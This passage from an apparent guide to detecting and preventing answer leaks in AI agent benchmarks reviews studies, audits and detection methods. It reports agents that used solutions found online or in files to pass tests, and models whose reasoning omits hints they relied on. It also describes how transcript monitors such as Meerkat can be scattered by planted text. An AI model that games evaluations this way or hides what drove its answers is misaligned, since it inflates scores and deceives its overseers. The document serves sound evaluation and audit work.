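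Intent does matter in judging whether a model will take a shortcut it knows is forbidden. NIST treats this as a separate issue with its own consequences for real use. A leak from the scaffold provides no evidence either way, because the model only read its prompt.

### Feedback that depends on the answer

A feedback message can leak an answer without containing it. If a question has two possible answers, telling the agent that its first answer was wrong reveals the right one. When there are more options, each such message rules out one of them. This leakage can make an agent look as if it had found its own mistakes.

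Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that this had happened in research on self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer and tries to improve it. Some earlier studies had checked the model's answer against the correct one, stopping if it was right and making the model try again if it was wrong. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this check, allowing up to two rounds of review. The tests were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require several facts (HotpotQA).

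| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed, stopping when correct | Reviewed twice, no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

With the signal, every score improved. Without it, every score got worse. The reason is simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the chance that a review corrects a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it spoils a right one. After one review, the expected scores are:

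With the signal: *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*

Without the signal: *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

The first can never be lower than *a*, however badly the model judges its own work, because the program keeps every correct answer. The second is higher than *a* only if the model fixes more wrong answers than it changes from right to wrong, which is what people normally mean by self-correction.

CommonSenseQA questions have five options. A program could start with GPT-3.5's first answers and pick one of the remaining options at random whenever it was told an answer was wrong. In two tries per question, it would find half of the answers GPT-3.5 had missed and score about 88%, close to the 89.7% GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its work. Starting from GPT-4's first answers, the program would score 91%, more than GPT-4 reached by reviewing its work.

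Those models are old, and newer evidence is more favourable to self-correction. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue. All the models corrected some of the errors within the same reply, without any outside signal. The planted errors still clearly lowered the accuracy of every model except the reasoning model R1. Huang and colleagues' results therefore don't prove that current models can't correct themselves. Their objection to the earlier experiments still holds, because a score obtained with the answer key doesn't show whether a model can correct itself.

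Feedback can also contain part of the task. In one earlier study, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt clearly asked for all of them. Coverage rose from 44% to 67% after self-correction, mostly because the feedback completed the instruction. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, a GPT-3.5 model scored 81.8% before any self-correction and 75.1% after it.

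Feedback in a benchmark is a problem only when the agent wouldn't have it in the situation the claim is about, so benchmarks don't need to remove all of it. A programmer can run code and read the error messages, so an agent that does the same has only permitted information. Huang and colleagues recommend using such feedback when it is available, for example when the task description includes tests. In World A, the environment tells the agent whether it has found the goal, and the task would make little sense without that message.

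### Evaluators that know the task

In many scaffolds, the feedback comes from a second call to a language model that evaluates the agent's progress. Whether this feedback leaks information about the hidden state depends on what the evaluator is given. Suppose an evaluator in World B scores every step and has access to the locations of the pits. It gives a low score when the agent turns towards the wrong gap, so the agent can turn back in time. By the third wall, the agent has received all 3 bits. An evaluator that reads only what the agent has read can't reveal any of them, because if the feedback *L* depends only on the permitted information *P*, then *I*(*L*; *X* | *P*) = 0, however well the evaluator reasons.

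It could still supply rules or strategy. Kadu and Krishnan discuss this possibility for their system, ReflexGrad, which they present as working without demonstrations. After every action in ALFWorld, an evaluator gives a score from 0 to 10. Five low scores in a row trigger a diagnosis of what went wrong and a new plan. ReflexGrad raised GPT-5's success rate from 46.3% to 88.1%, and that of the much smaller Qwen-3-8B from 35.1% to 75.4%. The game itself checks whether a task is solved, so overly high evaluator scores can't directly inflate these figures.

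In an appendix, Kadu and Krishnan ask whether the evaluator acts as a hidden demonstration. Its prompt contains only the task, the latest action, the observations before and after it, and the scoring scale. But the models were trained on large amounts of web text, which probably includes descriptions of ALFWorld. The evaluator may therefore have learned that heating something requires a microwave, and give low scores to an agent that tries the stove. Kadu and Krishnan acknowledge that information can reach the agent this way and don't claim that their system is free of such help.

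They give two reasons to think the effect is limited. First, the gains were almost the same for both models, at 41.8 and 40.3 points, although the smaller one presumably knows less about the game. Second, with the smaller model, ReflexGrad scored 5.2 points lower than a method that uses one demonstration, mainly on tasks that involve heating an object or examining it under a lamp. Knowing the right appliance matters most on those tasks, so an evaluator that fully conveyed this knowledge should have closed the gap.

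Both arguments are suggestive at best. Similar total gains can hide differences between tasks. The smaller model was 23 points behind GPT-5 on heating and 30 points behind on examining, but less than 10 points behind on each of the other kinds of task. We would expect this pattern if stored knowledge about the game contributed a lot. A rerun with random scores instead of the evaluator's would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report one.

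Any leak may come through the written diagnosis rather than the evaluator, which returns only a number. In one of the published examples, the agent tries to heat a tomato on a stove, and the diagnosis includes the rule that "ALFWorld's heat verb requires a microwave". A demonstration would have shown this kind of rule, and the diagnosis puts it in the context for the agent to follow. None of the printed prompts contains the rule, so the model probably recalled it from training. The same model also chooses the actions, so the scaffold may only have brought out knowledge that the agent already had. This is a weaker case of leakage than an answer key, but it undermines a claim that the agent discovered the rule by trial and error.

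### Answers the agent fetches during a run

When an agent can open files or search the web, it may find the answer without help from the scaffold. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls this solution contamination. It can happen even when training contamination is ruled out because the benchmark was released after the model.

CAISI found cases in its own past evaluations. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from hacking competitions, GPT-5 succeeded three times and OpenAI's earlier model o3 once by using solutions published online. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix old bugs in real software, o3 twice used a later version of the software that already contained the fix. CAISI had also accidentally left the solution to a Cybench puzzle in a settings file, where agents found it. Successful shortcuts were rare on most of its benchmarks, but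 attempts were much more common. CAISI warns that its search may have missed some cases.

Kapoor and colleagues likewise report agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied agents that use web search to answer questions. Three Perplexity agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers for about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-level questions. Blocking the site that hosted such copies lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15% across the study's three benchmarks. If that means percentage points, the site added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. Han and colleagues consider even small effects important there because one point can change the ranking. They also found signs that other sites provided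 answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, agents did no better overall on questions for which they retrieved a copy than on the others.

A later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found much more exposure in medicine, where exam questions circulate widely online. It distinguishes three levels of leak: a search result that points to benchmark material, a page with the question but no answer, and a page with both. On MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the study's main agent retrieved the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answers were correct 19% of the time when it reached a page with the answer and 79% of the time one step later. The 19% figure is artificially low because the study counted missing provisional answers as wrong, but that alone can't explain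 such a large increase.

Merely coming across benchmark material didn't reliably help the agent. In four of the six tests, it did better on questions where this happened, and in the other two it did worse. Pages with the question but no answer also had mixed effects.

Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. That figure appears to come from medical and related questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions without any sign of benchmark material. The comparison assumes that both groups of questions are equally difficult. The agent retrieved the answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could account for at most 2 points. The same calculation gives a negative effect for two of the other tests. The evidence that agents use answers they find is therefore much stronger than the estimate of how much this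 raises their overall scores.

An agent can find many leaked answers without scoring much higher. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search, but it scored 97% without it, so the leaked answers had little room to raise its score. On a harder test, the same behaviour could make a much larger difference.

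Dong and colleagues point out that on the live web, finding information is part of the ability that a benchmark measures. An agent that finds a train time on the operator's website has therefore done its job. But if it finds the time in a published answer key, its success doesn't show that it can answer travel questions that aren't in a benchmark.

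## How to detect a leak

Searching the context can show that a leak is present, planting a false hint can show that the agent relies on it, and rerunning the task without the leak can show how much the leak changes the score. No single method does all three, so an audit usually has to combine several.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search the context for the answer | The answer was within the agent's reach | Paraphrased or encoded answers |
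| Compare contexts across hidden layouts | Some text depends on the hidden state | Hints that are the same in every episode |
| Compare the score with the uninformed ceiling | The agent had extra information, or the environment or grader is faulty | Leaks that help an agent without lifting it above the ceiling |
| Remove or replace the text | The text affects this agent's score | Whether another agent would benefit |
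| Plant a false hint | The agent acts on the hint | Reliance that takes a less obvious form |
| Run a blind baseline | The suspected leak is enough to earn a certain score | Every shortcut the baseline does not try |
| Read transcripts | The agent opened, copied or cited the answer | Use that the agent never mentions |

### Searching everything the agent can read

The easiest check is a text search. The tester records a complete run, including the prompt at every step, the tool output and all files the agent could open. A program then searches this record for the episode's answer, such as the goal's coordinates, and for phrases that suggest a leak, such as "expected output". A person then reads each hit in context.

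*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to a benchmark in which a model interviews a simulated business client and then builds an agent for it. Before any scored run, a program searched the agent's files, the records of its model calls and the event log for signs of privileged files, pointers to the evaluation data and other leaked context. The scan was deliberately oversensitive. It produced 348 hits across seven tasks, and the people who read them found no real leaks. One trigger was the phrase "ground truth", which agents also use for test cases they invent themselves.

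A person has to read the hits to weed out false alarms like these 348, but reading them doesn't reveal how many leaks the scan missed. A tester can estimate the share it missed by planting known leaks. If the scan finds all 20 planted leaks, the tester can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of leaks of the same kind. The scan could still miss leaks that take a different form.

The most obvious leaks that a text search misses are paraphrases. In World A, a prompt can give the goal's position as "column 4, row 2", "(4, 2)" or "three right and one up from the start", and a search for one of these misses the others. Searching for short strings also produces false alarms, because "(4, 2)" appears whenever the agent itself stands on that square. Some leaks don't contain the answer. In AppSci-Bench, the agent could have learned from the name of one log file that its client was a simulation,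 so Srivastava and colleagues kept that file out of its reach.

In a simulated world, the tester can catch paraphrases without having to guess the wording:

1. Create several layouts that differ only in their hidden state, such as World A with each of its 24 possible goals.
2. Send the same scripted moves to two layouts at a time, avoiding both goals.
3. Compare the two resulting contexts character by character.

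Nothing the agent is allowed to know differs between the two runs, so the contexts should be identical. Any difference that depends on the layout is a leak, even if it is encrypted or is only a missing item in a list of moves. The tester first has to hold time stamps and random numbers constant, since they would otherwise cause harmless differences. Testing only two goals isn't enough, because if both are in the same row, the test would miss a hint about the row.

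This comparison can't detect text that is the same in every episode, such as advice on how to search. It is also hard to apply to tasks with a single fixed answer, such as repairing a particular bug, because there is no second layout to compare.

### Comparing the score with the ceiling

A score can reveal a leak even when nobody has found the text responsible. Without a leak, no agent can succeed in World A more than one third of the time on average. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 30 episodes. The probability that an agent at the ceiling would do at least this well by luck is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

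*P*(*X* ≥ 20) = Σ C(30, *k*) (1/3)^*k* (2/3)^(30−*k*), summed from *k* = 20 to 30, ≈ 0.00019

The probability is about 1 in 5,200, and it is lower for an agent that searches imperfectly. The calculation is exact, so it also works for small samples.

A tester who accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm needs at least 17 successes in 30 episodes. A tester who checks 50 models should divide that risk by 50, because among so many models, one may reach 17 by chance without using a leak. This raises the threshold to 20 successes.

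If a score is above the ceiling, at least one assumption behind the ceiling is wrong, and the tester has to find out which. The prompt may contain a leak, but the environment may also favour certain squares, the move counter may be broken, or the grader may count failures as successes.

A score below the ceiling does not rule out a leak. A hint could triple an agent's score from 10% to 30% and still leave it below the ceiling of one third. Occasional leaks are also hard to detect. If the scaffold reveals the goal in one episode out of ten, a perfect searcher's success rate rises only from 33% to 40%. The tester would need about 320 episodes for an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level.

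When the ceiling is 100%, as in Sasso and colleagues' grid with its 50 moves, no success rate can exceed it, but the number of moves can still reveal a leak. In World A without a move limit, an uninformed agent checks at most one new square per move, so it needs at least (1 + 2 + … + 24)/24 = 12.5 moves on average. An agent that knows the goal's position needs only about 4.2. An average reliably below 12.5 is evidence of a leak, even if every agent eventually succeeds.

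### Removing or replacing the suspected text

The tester measures how much a hint changes the score by running the same layouts with and without it. Suppose World A allows 12 moves instead of 8, which raises the ceiling to 50%, and an agent plays each of 100 layouts once with the hint and once without it.

| | Solved without the hint | Failed without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the hint | 40 | 35 |
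| Failed with the hint | 5 | 20 |

The agent solves 75% of the layouts with the hint and 45% without it. The difference of 30 percentage points comes entirely from the 40 layouts where the outcome changed. If *b* = 35 is the number solved only with the hint, *c* = 5 the number solved only without it, and *n* = 100 the number of layouts, the standard error of the difference is:

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(40 − 9) / 100 ≈ 0.056

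The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 19 to 41 points. If the tester had used different layouts for the two conditions and got the same success rates, the interval would have been wider, from 17 to 43 points. If the hint had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 5 would occur about once in 700,000 experiments.

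Language models often choose their replies partly at random, so an agent can fail on a layout it solved before. This could explain the five layouts that the agent solved only without the hint, even if the hint didn't mislead it. Running the same prompt twice shows how many outcomes change by chance alone.

The 30 points measure the effect of all the deleted text, which may have shown the agent how to write a command or explained part of the task, as well as leaking an answer. The mismatched ALFWorld examples have this problem because they removed both a similar solution and some of the necessary commands.

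*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows how misleading deletion can be. Xu and Gao tested language models as judges, which read the log of a failed agent run and name the step that caused the failure. The logs came from 311 runs of an agent in a text game. The benchmark's creators had inserted an error at one step of each run, and in all but one log, that step was the last with any written reasoning from the agent. A judge could therefore find the error 99.7% of the time by choosing the last step with reasoning, without reading the reasoning itself.

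GPT-4.1 identified the correct step in 58.8% of the logs, apparently by using the content of the reasoning, which was legitimate evidence. When Xu and Gao deleted the reasoning, its accuracy fell by 43.7 points. That drop could also have meant that GPT-4.1 relied on where the reasoning stopped, which was at the error. But when they kept the original reasoning and added more to the later steps, so that it no longer stopped there, accuracy fell by only 4.2 points.

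Replacing a suspected leak with a placebo is usually more informative than deleting it. The placebo has the same length, format and position as the original text but reveals nothing about the hidden state. In World A, "The goal is in row 4" could become "The board has 5 rows". The difference in results between the original and the placebo measures the effect of the information, while the difference between the placebo and an empty space measures the effect of having some text there.

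A good placebo also has to resemble what it replaces. In another version of the test, Xu and Gao filled the empty reasoning fields with the same generic sentence at every step. This worked less well than realistic reasoning about the task for distinguishing judges that relied on the flaw from those that didn't.

### Planting a false hint

To test whether an agent relies on a hint, the tester replaces it with a wrong one and watches what the agent does. In World A, the prompt would name a random square that isn't the goal. An agent that ignores this hint would take a shortest route to the named square by chance in at most one third of episodes. The squares lie at eight different distances from the start, and any walk can reach only one square at each distance by a shortest route, so it can reach at most 8 of the 24 squares this way. An agent that goes straight to the named square in 28 of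 30 episodes is clearly following the hint.

The test is even simpler in World B. If the prompt falsely labels the pit in the first wall as the safe gap, an agent that follows the prompt falls in every time. An agent that ignores the prompt falls in half the time, so its chance of falling in during all of ten episodes is about one in a thousand.

Following a false hint proves that the agent reads the text and acts on it, but it doesn't show how much the true hint improves the score. An agent with plenty of moves may walk to the wrong square, find nothing and then search the rest of the board successfully. A low score with false hints doesn't measure ability either, since the tester has misled the agent.

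The test needs a control for changes unrelated to the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions and found that models switched answers about 1 to 5% of the time because of randomness or sensitivity to wording. Hints have a much larger effect. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models 498 questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Averaged over six kinds of hint, the models switched to the suggested answer in 20 to 45% of cases. An agent in World A may follow a false hint more often, because it has no knowledge of its own that could contradict the hint.

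An agent that doesn't follow a false hint may still depend on the real one. Xu and Gao found this in four judges they had trained on the benchmark's labels. These judges scored 99.7 to 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. Adding reasoning through the final step lowered their accuracy by 31 to 99 points, but they switched to that step in at most 8.4% of the cases where they had originally chosen the last step with reasoning. The judges had learned to depend on where the reasoning ended, even though they rarely followed it when it moved.

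The added text also made the task slightly harder for other reasons. A simple classifier that had no access to where the reasoning stopped lost 9 points, so this extra difficulty explains only a small part of the largest losses. A tester should therefore report both how often the agent follows the false hint and how much its score falls.

### Running blind baselines

A blind baseline is a simple policy that receives the suspected leak but not the current state of the task. If it scores well, the leak alone is enough for a good score.

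| Baseline | What it does | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Repeats the actions of a demonstration in order | The test repeats the demonstrated episode, or its layouts hardly vary |
| Nearest example | Picks the demonstration with the most similar task description and repeats it | Test tasks closely resemble the examples |
| Hint only | Acts on the hint and ignores all observations | The hint replaces the ability being tested |
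| No action | Returns an empty response | The grader or the task is faulty |

In World A, a hint-only policy given the goal's row always succeeds, so an agent that always succeeds with this hint has not shown that it can search beyond that row. A replay baseline tests whether copying a demonstration is enough to pass, whereas the replay control in LMAct tested whether models could copy one.

Researchers used such baselines in navigation before language-model agents became common. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) studied a benchmark in which a program follows written directions through photographs of real homes. They trained the same program with some inputs blanked out. Every version still received its previous action and the list of possible moves. The table shows how often each version reached its destination in homes that were not used in training.

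| What the program received | Trained along the correct route | Trained along routes it chose itself |
|---|---|---|
| Directions and images | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| Directions only | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Images only | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% |

With the first training method, the program did slightly better without images, so its score was no evidence that it could use them. Even the version without directions or images beat the benchmark's published baseline, which walked in a random direction and scored 16.3%. With the second training method, the complete program led by about 8 points. The blind baselines therefore exposed a weakness in one combination of program and training, but they didn't show that the task could be solved equally well without vision.

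Thomason and colleagues found a clearer contrast in tests with questions about a simulated home. In one dataset, a program that saw only the question answered 48.8% correctly, compared with 19.8% for always giving the most common answer. In another, whose creators had randomised the scenes, both methods scored 41.7%, while a program that also saw the scene scored 88.3%.

A replay baseline is especially informative when every episode starts in the same way. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) examines this situation in a collection of Atari games that respond identically whenever a player makes the same moves. The paper compares the Brute, a program that mostly repeats the best sequence of actions it has found so far, with DQN, which learns to choose actions from the screen.

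The researchers introduced "sticky actions" to distinguish memorised sequences from play that responds to the game. At every step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
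| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in two of the five normal games. With sticky actions, it lost most of its score in all five, while DQN's scores hardly changed. Someone who saw only the normal Asterix scores would have concluded that the Brute was the better player.

A disturbance, such as a repeated step, can reveal whether a language-model agent is replaying a stored route. But it can also hurt the performance of an agent that isn't replaying one, for example by pushing it into a pit. The tester therefore needs to compare the results with those of an agent that definitely has no stored route.

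A task may still contain a leak even when a blind baseline fails. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed this with a test in which a program reads two sentences and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A program given only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Other researchers had treated the questions that such a baseline got wrong as genuinely hard. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised accuracy to 74.6%, so with one more word the program could solve about 15% of the "hard" questions. For example, the word "camera" helped it reject the claim that a boy was crying, because the training examples included several children smiling at a camera.

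They also constructed a version in which each sentence contained half of a code for the answer, so a baseline that saw one sentence could only guess, while a program that saw both could be right every time. The same could happen in World B if the prompt gave each wall a colour, a tool gave it a number, and only the combination revealed which gap held the pit. Baselines that used only one of the clues would stay at 12.5%, but an agent that combined them could always reach the exit.

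An agent doesn't necessarily use every shortcut that a baseline can exploit. In Xu and Gao's text-game logs, a classifier that read each step in isolation found the inserted error in all 311 runs. GPT-4.1 scored far lower and was barely affected when the researchers reworded the step with the error, so it apparently didn't rely on the shortcut.

Xu and Gao therefore recommend checking how an agent performs on the cases that the baseline gets wrong. In another of their datasets, with 163 failed runs, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the words of one step both scored 82 for identifying the correct step. But GPT-4.1 was right in 46 of the 81 runs that the classifier missed, so the classifier's shortcut alone can't explain GPT-4.1's score.

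The tie also depended on the mix of failures in the dataset. The classifier was about 18 points better on errors that researchers had inserted, while GPT-4.1 was about 35 points better on natural ones. In the text-game logs, the baseline classifier, which read single steps, made no mistakes, so there were none to check.

### Reading transcripts at scale

A transcript can show directly that an agent opened an answer file or copied a solution. A large benchmark produces thousands of transcripts, so auditors use language models to read them. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, to find the test tasks among TAU-bench's examples. With this kind of tool, the auditor writes a rubric that describes the behaviour to look for and how to recognise it. A language model compares each transcript with the rubric and points to the relevant passages.

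For World A, a rubric could ask for runs in which the agent names a specific goal square before it has found the goal. The auditor might proceed as follows:

1. Try the rubric on a few transcripts whose correct labels are known, and clarify it where the model's decisions are wrong.
2. Apply it to every transcript, including those of failed runs.
3. Read all the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the others.

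The sample in the last step is necessary because automated readers miss problems, as the judge in Shao and colleagues' audit did. If an auditor reads 60 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and finds no problem, up to about 5% of the unflagged transcripts could have one, at 95% confidence.

Counts from such searches are therefore minimums. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give CAISI's figures as lower bounds. On the security benchmark Cybench, at least 0.3% of logs contained a success that depended on a solution from the internet. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, later found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 0.3% is a share of all logs, not just those of successful runs. But Stein and colleagues estimate that they found about four times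 as many cases as earlier audits.

An auditor can detect some leaks only by comparing several runs. In World A, an uninformed agent walks straight to the goal by luck in up to one third of episodes, but the chance of ten such runs in a row is at most about 1 in 59,000. A long series of correct commands looks like competent work in one transcript, but exactly the same series in many transcripts suggests that the agent has a stored recording.

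Stein and colleagues designed a program called Meerkat to find evidence that is spread over many transcripts:

1. A model converts each transcript into a list of numbers, so that similar transcripts get similar lists.
2. A clustering algorithm arranges the transcripts in a tree of broad groups and smaller subgroups.
3. A language-model agent receives the transcripts, the tree and a plain description of the violation. It can skip groups that look harmless and compare suspicious transcripts closely.
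4. The agent names sets of transcripts that together show a violation, and gives each transcript a score for how likely it is to belong to one.

Meerkat was tested on collections of transcripts in which a harmful project was split into six innocent-looking requests. In the hardest collections, these were hidden among about 600 transcripts. The measure was average precision, which is 1 when all the relevant transcripts are at the top of the ranking and about 0.01 here when the order is random. On biology requests, a monitor that read one transcript at a time scored near zero, while Meerkat scored 0.142. This is much better than chance, but an auditor would still have to read many harmless transcripts.

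Meerkat's results also vary between runs. On one of the hardest cases, with GPT-5.4 as the agent, it ranked the transcripts better than chance in only 10% of runs at the lowest reasoning effort. At the highest effort, which used about 13 times as much reasoning, it did so in 50%. A single audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that there is no problem. If each audit has a 50% chance of detecting a problem and the audits are independent, five audits will all miss it about 3% of the time.

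These experiments involved misuse, not prompt leaks, so the figures don't show how many leaks Meerkat would detect. The gain was smaller for reward hacking, which is often visible in one transcript. An attacker can also disrupt the clustering. When the researchers added text chosen to scatter related transcripts across the tree, Meerkat's average precision fell from 0.10 to 0.01. This wouldn't happen with an accidental leak, but a developer who plants answers might try it.

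Readers can't find a leak that doesn't appear in the transcript. When Stein and colleagues audited ForgeCode, they found the exact graded answers for two tasks in AGENTS.md files, but they could inspect only the parts of those files that appeared in the published transcripts.

### Why unmentioned hints may still matter

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent explicitly admits in this reasoning that it used a hint, that is good evidence that it did. In one ForgeCode run, the agent wrote that the expected answer was confirmed, copied it from AGENTS.md, and then checked its work by searching for the answer in the same file. But an agent may also use a hint without mentioning it in its reasoning.

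Researchers have planted hints in prompts and counted how often models mention the ones that change their answers. According to Young, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues in a prompt could influence models without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

One of Chua and Evans's experiments closely resembles a leak in a demonstration. They put a black square next to the correct answer in every worked example, then next to a possibly wrong answer in the test question. Three reasoning models acknowledged the square's influence in 17%, 25% and 35% of the cases where it changed their answers. The best model without special training in reasoning did so in 3%.

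Newer results are higher but vary widely. In Young's study of 12 models with openly available weights, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases where it had changed the answer. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint that pointed to a wrong answer | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| A claim that the model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
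| An expert's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer that an automated grader supposedly expects | 77.7% |
| An answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The answer key in the metadata is the closest to a typical benchmark leak, and models did not mention it in about 30% of the cases where it changed their answer. The measurement is also uncertain. A different automated method classified 82.6% of the same 10,276 cases as acknowledged. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in this study, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference.

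An auditor who has only the final answers will miss many admissions in the reasoning. A rough keyword count found references to the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

Agents receive much of their information through tools, and their reasoning may acknowledge using it less often than information in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. Among answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. For every model, this was less common when the information came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also stated the decision less often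 when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. The results suggest that reasoning is a particularly poor record of how agents use files and search results, although the study tested preferences rather than leaked answers, and stating a decision is a stricter standard than mentioning a hint.

A scaffold can also influence an agent through text that looks like the agent's own thoughts. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes tests in which researchers inserted hints into models' reasoning. The hints reliably changed the output, but the models often failed to disclose them. Qwen3-235B disclosed extreme hints only 17.9% of the time.

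These rates limit what an auditor can conclude when no transcript mentions a leaked hint. Suppose none of 30 transcripts mentions one. If the model mentions 70% of the hints it uses, the auditor can be 95% confident that it used the hint in at most about 14% of runs. If it mentions only 25%, the limit rises to 38%. To estimate this percentage for a particular model and kind of hint, the auditor can run a false-hint test and count how often the agent mentions the hint in the runs where it clearly follows it.

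## Designing tasks that do not leak

Designers can prevent many of the leaks that audits find in existing benchmarks. Before writing the prompt, they write down the claim the benchmark is meant to support and the information the agent may have. Every line the model reads, including the lines the scaffold adds, must then match something they wrote down.

### From a list to a prompt

Applying this method to World B reveals a flaw in its design. Without a leak, an agent can only guess at each wall, so careful and reckless agents both reach the exit in 12.5% of episodes, and the score measures luck. To measure caution, the designer could add an "inspect" command that agents can use without penalty to learn whether the next square in a given direction is a pit. The score could then support the claim that a model checks unknown squares before stepping onto them, without being reminded to.

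The permitted information for this claim is:

- the goal, which is to reach the exit, and the rule that a pit ends the episode in failure
- the positions of the walls, the gaps and the agent
- the commands and what they do
- the fact that each wall has one pit, on the left or the right with equal probability
- the results of the agent's own inspections in the current episode

The list includes neither the positions of the pits nor advice to inspect. The table compares a leaky prompt with one that follows the list. In this episode the pits are on the left, right and left, and the agent stands below the left gap in the first wall.

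| Leaky line | Problem | Clean line |
|---|---|---|
| Map LRL. Reach E. | The map's name spells out the pits | Map 7f3k. Reach E. |
| Each wall has two gaps. P marks the pit. | The symbol shows every pit | Each wall has two gaps, both marked "?". One is a pit, left or right with equal probability. |
| A pit ends the episode in failure. | None | A pit ends the episode in failure. |
| Inspect every gap before you enter it. | The advice supplies the caution under test | "Inspect" and a direction tells you whether the next square that way is a pit. |
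| Possible moves: left, right. | "Up" is missing because a pit lies above | Commands: up, down, left, right, inspect. |
| Example: right, up, up, left, left, up, up, right, right, up, up, left. | This is the route through the current map | Example replies from an empty room: "right", "inspect down". |
| Last time, the first pit was on the left. | The note comes from an earlier attempt at this map | (Deleted) |
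| You are in column 2, row 1. | None | You are in column 2, row 1. |

The clean prompt still includes the goal, the danger and every command, but the score now depends on the ability that the claim is about. If an agent inspects at each wall with probability *p* and otherwise guesses, it passes a wall with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, so its success rate is ((1 + *p*)/2)³. That is 12.5% for an agent that never inspects, 42% for one that inspects half the time and 100% for one that always does.

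The new command also lets an uninformed agent succeed in every episode, so a high success rate is no longer evidence of a leak. The transcripts can still provide evidence, because an uninformed agent will, on average, cross all three walls without inspecting anything in at most one episode out of eight.

What a prompt should include depends on the claim being tested. In the grid task of *Represented but Not Used* (2026), the prompt gives the target's coordinates at every step, along with the rules and a record of which squares the agent has found to be free or blocked. This is suitable for testing whether an agent can navigate partly known terrain, but not whether it can search for a target. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) describes a prompt that gives the model only the general rules and its own history of actions and observations. With this prompt, three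 small models typically beat a random walk on small mazes, while GPT-4o Mini did systematically worse than random.

### Fresh layouts and unrelated examples

Randomising the layout for every episode makes a memorised goal or a recorded route useless. This doesn't help if the context reveals the new layout, as the prompt in Sasso and colleagues' known-reward grid would have done.

Small worlds also have few layouts. World B has only eight, so a demonstration on a random layout will match the test episode one time in eight. A designer can choose a different layout for the demonstration, but an agent that knows this can rule that layout out, which raises its ceiling without inspections from 1/8 to 1/7. Both problems are negligible in a larger world.

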